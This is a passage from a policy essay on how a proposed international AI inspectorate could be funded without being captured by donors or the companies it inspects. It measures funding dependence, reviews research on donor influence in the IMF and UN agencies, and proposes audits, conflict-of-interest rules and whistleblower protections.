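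Governments and philanthropies would provide most of the money. The Secretary-General also suggested that a group of large technology platforms could donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. Raising $1 billion would take $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower rate. AI companies' sales would be far too small, so the plan would need a much wider group of online businesses.

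The plan cites a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, an agency that funds medicines. The comparison is weaker than it looks because France and other governments required airlines by law to collect that charge, whereas technology platforms could stop donating at any time. The other options include bonds that donor governments would repay over many years, and debt relief for countries that invest in AI.

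The proposal also lets companies supply computing credits and training at low cost in return for "access to emerging markets and talent pools". The UN's scientific panel on AI has since proposed its own global AI fund, and the researcher Bradley McNeil argued in Tech Policy Press that such gifts could deepen the dependence they are meant to reduce. For instance, a country might build its own data centre and still rely on Nvidia's chips and OpenAI's models.

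McNeil's warning is reasonable, but a country with no computing power is also dependent, and may prefer donated credits to nothing. A capacity fund can accept more risk from company money than an inspectorate can, because it doesn't judge the companies. The danger comes from having one organisation build capacity and inspect companies from the same account. If a developer gave €50 million a year in training and credits to poorer members, those members might hesitate to support an inspection of that developer.

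Poorer countries still have good reason to want a share of any levy, because they would be asked to support a body that mostly inspects companies elsewhere. Under the influenza framework, manufacturers' money similarly helps countries prepare for a pandemic and gives them a reason to share viruses. An AI treaty could impose one levy and split it by a fixed rule. A levy of 0.03% on €100 billion of revenue, for example, would raise €20 million for inspections and €10 million for poorer countries. Each part should have its own account and board, and members should not be able to move money from inspections to training when an inspection becomes inconvenient.

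## Testing a funding plan for dependence and signs of capture

An AI body could combine dues, a company levy, a few gifts and some borrowed staff. Each arrangement might look safe by itself while the combination left the body exposed to one country. Members should test the whole plan before they adopt it, repeat the test every year on the money and help the body actually received, and publish the results. Daugirdas (2021), a legal scholar at the University of Michigan, points out that funding decisions are often less visible than policy decisions, even though funding levels affect whether a policy achieves its goals.

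### Measuring dependence

The test starts with a list of everyone who supplies money, staff, equipment or information, including those who charge nothing. Five measures then show how exposed the body is:

- The largest supplier's share is the percentage of income that comes from one source.
- The earmarked share is the percentage of income that donors have earmarked.
- Months of reserve are the working capital fund divided by average monthly spending.
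- Replacement time is how long the body would need to find a substitute for a supplier, check it and start using it.
- The concentration index is the sum of the squares of all the suppliers' shares. It equals 1 if one supplier pays for everything and approaches zero if many suppliers pay a little each.

Economists use the same index to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same index value, which is easier to picture.

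Under Plan A, the example body relies on gifts. Three governments give €35 million, €20 million and €15 million, and thirty others give €1 million each. The squares of the three large shares are 0.1225, 0.04 and 0.0225, and the squares of the thirty small shares total only 0.003, so the index is 0.188. Although the body has 33 donors, its income is as concentrated as if it came from about five equal donors.

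Plan B combines dues from states with a levy on companies. Two states pay €22 million and €15 million, 43 others pay €1 million each, and ten companies pay €2 million each. The index is 0.079, about the same as if thirteen funders paid equal amounts.

Both plans include a reserve of one-twelfth of the budget, or €8.3 million. If the largest donor withdrew under Plan A, the body would lose about €2.9 million a month, and the reserve would cover the gap for 2.9 months. Under Plan B, it would lose €1.8 million a month, and the reserve would last 4.5 months. The table assumes that the three large donors in Plan A earmark €45 million between them.

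| Measure | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest supplier's share | 35% | 22% |
| Share of the three largest | 70% | 39% |
| Earmarked share | 45% | 0% |
| Concentration index | 0.188 | 0.079 |
| Equivalent number of equal suppliers | 5.3 | 12.6 |
| Months of reserve | 1 | 1 |
| Time the reserve covers the loss of the largest supplier | 2.9 months | 4.5 months |
| Reserve needed to cover that loss for a year | €35 million | €22 million |

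Plan B has the same reserve and is better on every other measure, but its reserve would still run out before the end of a year-long dispute with its largest payer. If members capped any one payer at 15% and the 43 small payers covered the difference, the index would fall to 0.055 and the reserve would last 6.7 months in such a dispute.

Existing bodies give some idea of what is normal. The IAEA's two largest payers owe about 25% and 19% of its dues, which puts its index at almost 0.10 before counting the other members. According to the Lowy Institute's *The donor dependency trap in multilateral finance*, the United States, Germany, France and the United Kingdom supply almost half the funding of more than 200 multilateral organisations, and donors earmark 81% of the funding of UN agencies. Plan A would therefore look fairly good on earmarking by UN standards, which suggests that those standards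 are too lax for an inspectorate.

Members could agree in advance that certain results require action. For example, the director general might have to propose a remedy within six months if the index exceeds 0.10 or the earmarked share exceeds 10%. These limits are a matter of judgement, but it's easier to agree on them before anyone knows which donor will exceed them.

### What the figures leave out

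The index for Plan B treats every supplier as separate. If eight of the ten companies are based in the country that pays €22 million, that country and its companies supply €38 million. Counting them as one supplier raises the index to 0.172. If they all stopped paying, the reserve would last 2.6 months, less than under Plan A. A government can't stop its companies' payments as easily as its own, especially if other countries collect the levy on sales in their markets. But it could pass a law that forbids the companies to pay, so members should calculate the index both ways.

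The reserve figures also assume that money arrives evenly through the year and that the reserve is full when trouble starts. A body that has already spent its reserve while waiting for late dues has no protection left.

The index's most serious omission is a supplier that accounts for little of the budget but provides something nobody else can. Suppose a university team checks the example body's monitoring devices for tampering and charges €200,000 a year. That is 0.2% of the budget, so the team has practically no effect on the index, but if it withdrew, inspectors could no longer trust the devices.

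Of the five measures, only replacement time reveals this problem. The costs and times in the table are assumptions, although the three years for the data centre fit Harack and colleagues' view that serious investment could make verification of AI data centres possible within a few years.

| Supplier | Share of budget | Time to replace | What stops | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest payer in Plan B | 22% | 12 months | About a fifth of all work | A reserve that lasts 4.5 months |
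| University team that checks devices | 0.2% | 18 months | Reliable site inspections | Two trained engineers on the permanent staff |
| Jointly verified data centre | 5% | 3 years | Tests of unreleased models | A second centre in another country |
| Developer under inspection | 0% in gifts | Impossible | Tests of its unreleased model | A treaty duty to give access |

For each supplier on the list, members should ask what the body could still do after a week, three months and a year if that supplier left tomorrow. They should not adopt a plan if losing any one supplier would stop a core job before a substitute was ready. The developer has no substitute, so for that supplier the plan depends on the treaty's access rules.

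A body that passes this test is harder to threaten, but its decisions may still not be independent, because officials may favour even a supplier that could do them little harm.

### Does money or nationality change decisions?

Researchers have found several ways that donors and staff influence international organisations. Dreher and Lang (2016) surveyed the empirical literature and concluded that these organisations' behaviour often reflects the interests of politicians, bureaucrats and interest groups. Because any of these groups might have shaped a particular decision, it is hard to attribute that decision to a donor.

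Purchasing gives fairly direct evidence of donor influence. An analysis of 20 UN organisations from 2013 to 2018 found that they favoured companies from donor countries, even though international officials, not governments, chose the suppliers. This advantage came mainly from the number of a donor's nationals on the staff. Countries whose nationals headed an organisation had no such advantage, which suggests that the favouritism came from lower-ranking staff. It may not have been deliberate, because staff may simply know more about companies at home, and donor countries may have more firms that make the right goods.

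The nationality of an organisation's leaders seems to matter more for who gets jobs there. Another group of researchers studied 25 UN agencies, including the IAEA and WHO, from 1996 to 2022. When a country's national served as head or deputy head, the country's professional staff in that agency grew by about 4% more the following year than it otherwise would have. A country with 100 such staff would gain about 20 extra over five years. The researchers found no unusual growth before the appointments, which makes it less likely that governments won both the leadership posts and the jobs through the same campaign.

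The appointments also brought in more voluntary money from the leader's country. The effect on staffing looked stronger in agencies that relied less on dues, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it's weak evidence that dues protect recruitment.

Governments may treat jobs for their nationals and earmarks as substitutes. Research on rich donors found that those with more of their nationals on an agency's staff earmarked their gifts less strictly. An AI body whose earmarked share of funding fell from 45% to 10% might therefore be no more independent if the same donors had filled its technical posts with their nationals. The yearly test should combine the earmarked share with the share of technical posts held by donors' nationals.

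Contracts and jobs are not findings about a country's conduct. The closest evidence on such findings comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble and sets policy conditions in return. In *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations*, Lang, Wellner and Kentikelenis (2024) collected career data on 835 mission chiefs, the officials mainly responsible for individual countries, and matched the chiefs to more than 15,000 loan conditions from 1980 to 2016.

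Because the IMF moved these officials between countries, the researchers could compare how demanding the same person was in different places. They estimated each official's habits from other postings and used them to predict the conditions on the current loan. An official one standard deviation more demanding than average attached about 2.2 (6%) more conditions. Officials who had studied in economics departments known for their faith in free markets were more likely to demand spending cuts and market reforms.

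Staff members' shared professional background could also explain much of what looks like donor influence. If an AI body hired most of its testers from two companies, the testers might share those companies' ideas about risk without anyone asking them to. Hiring people with different training might help, but a rule against outside instructions would not.

The effect of officials' own views was no longer statistically significant when the borrower was a close ally of the United States, the IMF's largest shareholder. Lang and colleagues had expected this, because powerful members tend to leave staff alone until an important interest is at stake. The result could also mean that the data on allies were too noisy to detect an effect. If the researchers' interpretation is right, a body's independence in routine cases is weak evidence that it will stay independent in a case that a great power cares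 about. An AI body should therefore examine its few most sensitive cases separately instead of relying on averages.

Money can also weaken an organisation without changing any particular decision. Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023), in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, examined 7,571 development projects from 1990 to 2020 and found that earmarking lowered their performance and cost-effectiveness. Extra reporting to donors is a plausible reason. Donors might also earmark money for harder projects, which would make earmarking look worse than it is.

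*How Financial Resources Affect the Autonomy of International Public Administrations* covers 15 UN agencies. Those that became more dependent on voluntary money later had a smaller proportion of permanent staff. The shift could be sensible, since short projects need temporary staff, but an inspector whose contract ends next year has more to lose by annoying a donor than a permanent employee does. An AI body should therefore record how many of the people with a say in its findings hold permanent posts.

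### What protects an organisation's autonomy

In *Making International Institutions Work* (2023), the Oxford political scientist Ranjit Lall argues that governments pursuing narrow interests damage international institutions more than officials who escape control do. He assembled data on 54 institutions, including WHO but not the IAEA or the OPCW, and measured their performance with ratings from five donor governments and a network of donors.

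He also scored each institution's autonomy twice, once by its written rules and once by how it worked in practice. The scores covered whether staff could propose policies, draft the budget and set the agenda, whether a single government could block decisions, and whether the institution had non-state income.

Autonomy in practice was closely associated with performance. An increase of one standard deviation in practical autonomy corresponded to a move from the middle of the performance ranking to the 74th percentile, compared with only the 52nd percentile for the same increase in written autonomy.

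This result weakens the case for trying to prevent capture by drafting a better treaty. Rules can fail in practice, as they have at the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the UN's agency for food and farming. Lall's earlier article, *Beyond Institutional Design*, explains that the FAO's constitution makes the director-general responsible for proposing programmes and drafting the budget. In practice, committees of government delegates do most of this. Members also decide almost everything by consensus, even where the rules call for a vote, so one unhappy government can hold up a decision.

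The World Food Programme (WFP) had similar rules but kept its independence. Its staff write the plans and budgets, and during the Cold War they pushed through projects in Cuba, Vietnam and other Soviet allies despite opposition from the United States, their largest donor. The WFP relies on voluntary contributions and would score poorly on the dependence measures, so a body can depend on a donor and still resist it.

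Lall attributes such resilience to allies and to work that governments find hard to monitor. Partners such as charities, research groups and other international bodies can protest government interference and supply money or expertise. An increase of one standard deviation in the number, depth and variety of these partnerships corresponded to a move from the 50th to the 78th percentile for practical autonomy. Institutions that designed policies or ran field operations also had much more autonomy than those that didn't.

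These results call for caution because good performance may earn an institution more autonomy, rather than autonomy improving performance. When Lall used a statistical method to separate the two effects, the estimated benefit of autonomy became larger. But the method assumes that partnerships improve performance only by increasing autonomy, and Lall acknowledges in his earlier article that partners might also improve performance directly by filling gaps in an institution's abilities.

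The ratings come from donor governments too, which may value efficient delivery more than impartiality. But the ratings match surveys that include people in developing countries reasonably well, so they probably don't just reflect rich donors' preferences.

Some of the findings don't transfer well to an AI inspectorate. Lall's score counts money from companies and foundations as a source of autonomy because it makes an institution less dependent on governments. A large gift from an AI developer would therefore improve the inspectorate's score while making it less independent of a company it inspects. Universities, consumer groups and national institutes from many countries would be safer allies if they don't rely on developers for funding.

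Lall also classes compliance monitoring as work that governments can easily observe, because most bodies only collect reports from states. Most governments would find it harder to check the work of an AI body that ran its own tests, but the United States and China might not, because they have their own experts.

Treaty rules may still matter despite these results, because Lall's measure of written autonomy doesn't cover rules on dismissing a director, publishing gifts or protecting staff. But an annual check should record who actually writes the inspection plan and how often members vote, as well as what the treaty provides.

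### Signs of capture

Capture would show in a pattern of decisions, so the body has to keep records that can be used to compare how it treats suppliers with how it treats everyone else. The table lists four signs of capture and a possible innocent explanation for each.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Records that help to tell the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Staff drop inspections in a supplier's country | A site closed, an inspector fell ill or money ran out | Who cancelled each visit and why; what happened at similar sites elsewhere |
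| Findings become milder before publication | Reviewers found a mistake or the company supplied new evidence | Every draft, with the author of and reason for each change |
| Staff avoid a topic | The risk has shrunk or another body covers it | Rejected proposals; outside experts' rankings of risks |
| One country's nationals keep filling a post | That country has most of the qualified people | The list of applicants and how the panel scored them |

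Simple statistics can help show whether cancelled inspections are concentrated in one country by chance. Suppose the example body plans 40 visits in country A and 60 elsewhere, and by December it has cancelled 12 in A and six elsewhere. If all 100 visits had been equally likely to be cancelled, the chance that 12 or more of the 18 cancellations would be in A is only about 1.2%.

That result deserves an investigation, but it isn't proof. If auditors made a similar comparison for 30 countries, they would have roughly a 30% chance each year of finding at least one gap that unusual by luck. They should look for a pattern that lasts several years and read the reasons for the cancellations. Even a real difference might exist because A's data centres are newer and less often ready for inspectors.

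Softened findings are harder to count. One example is the World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking, which compared how easy countries made it to run a company. In 2021, a law firm hired by the Bank reported that senior managers had pressed staff in 2017 to reconsider China's score, while the Bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital. Staff changed some of the data, and China ranked 78th instead of 85th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, disputed the report's account of her role.

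In Chile's case, critics suspected that staff had manipulated the country's results because they disliked its left-wing government's policies, as Lang and colleagues mention. The same ranking therefore attracted suspicions of both outside pressure and personal bias. A record of the drafts would show that a number changed, but investigators would need emails and interviews to find out why.

Capture is hardest to detect when it keeps a topic from being studied at all. Each year, the body could ask outside scientists who haven't seen its work plan to list the ten most serious risks, then explain publicly why its plan leaves any of them out. It should be able to say that a risk is too expensive to study or that no reliable test exists. But if it gives the same explanation every year for a risk that would embarrass one large supplier, members have good reason to ask for a fuller one.

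Reserved posts are easier to see. Every president of the World Bank has been an American, and every head of the IMF has been a European. Governments defend such patterns by pointing to the candidates' qualifications, but a study of 34 international organisations found no link between a country's supply of well-educated candidates and its share of professional staff. Countries do differ in how many suitable people they have, though, and relevant experience may matter more than degrees. Members of an AI body should worry most if one country keeps the job of choosing inspections or approving findings, even if it has only a modest number of staff overall.

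### Who should run the check

The director general should supply the records but shouldn't judge them, because a director who has given in to a donor has a reason to find nothing wrong. The oversight body could divide the judging among four arrangements.

External auditors should calculate the dependence measures, since they already check the accounts. International bodies often appoint a member state's national audit office, but an AI body should exclude the audit offices of its largest suppliers and change auditors every six years or so. A financial auditor can't tell whether a test result is right, so the team also needs technical experts. Each year they could choose ten cases at random, add the two or three most politically sensitive ones, and follow each from the first proposal to the published finding. If this cost €500,000, it would take 0.5% of the example body's budget.

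A conflict-of-interest committee, not the person concerned, should decide who must stay out of a case. The full membership could elect five outsiders to the committee for single terms, with none from the largest suppliers or the companies under inspection. The committee would review staff members' declarations and the terms of every large gift, and publish its decisions without private details. Because it would depend heavily on what people declare, the auditors should check a sample of the declarations.

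Staff who disagree with a finding need an official way to object. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets an employee file a "differing professional opinion". A panel reviews it, and the commission can publish the file if the employee agrees. An AI oversight body could do the same, after removing company secrets and attaching the managers' reply. Critics would quote the objections, but they can do more damage with a leaked document that has no reply.

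After a suspected chlorine attack in Douma, Syria, in 2018, OPCW investigators reported in 2019 that they had reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. Leaked documents then showed that an engineer at the organisation doubted that two gas cylinders had fallen from the air. Russia used the leaks to attack the whole investigation.

The OPCW's director-general replied that the two former staff members behind the dissent had seen only part of the evidence and had breached confidentiality. In 2023 a separate OPCW team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. The engineer may well have been wrong, but governments could have judged that more easily if the OPCW had published the objection and its answer together.

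Whistleblowers may be the only people who know that a manager changed a result after a call from a government. At the World Bank, nobody reported the *Doing Business* irregularities through internal channels until June 2020, more than two years after the change to China's score. An AI body's staff should be able to report concerns to the auditors or the conflict-of-interest committee without telling their managers. If the body dismisses or demotes someone within two years of their reporting a concern, it should have to prove that it had another reason.

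Staff also need somewhere to appeal, because international organisations usually have immunity from national courts. The tribunal that ruled for José Bustani took about 15 months, so an AI body should keep paying whistleblowers while their appeals are pending. It should also give them a secure way to pass on evidence about unreleased models, so that they can report misconduct without leaking a company's secrets.

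A seconded specialist would still be vulnerable, because the government that lent them could punish them after they went home. Every secondment agreement should therefore forbid retaliation, and the body should stop accepting staff from any government that breaks the agreement.
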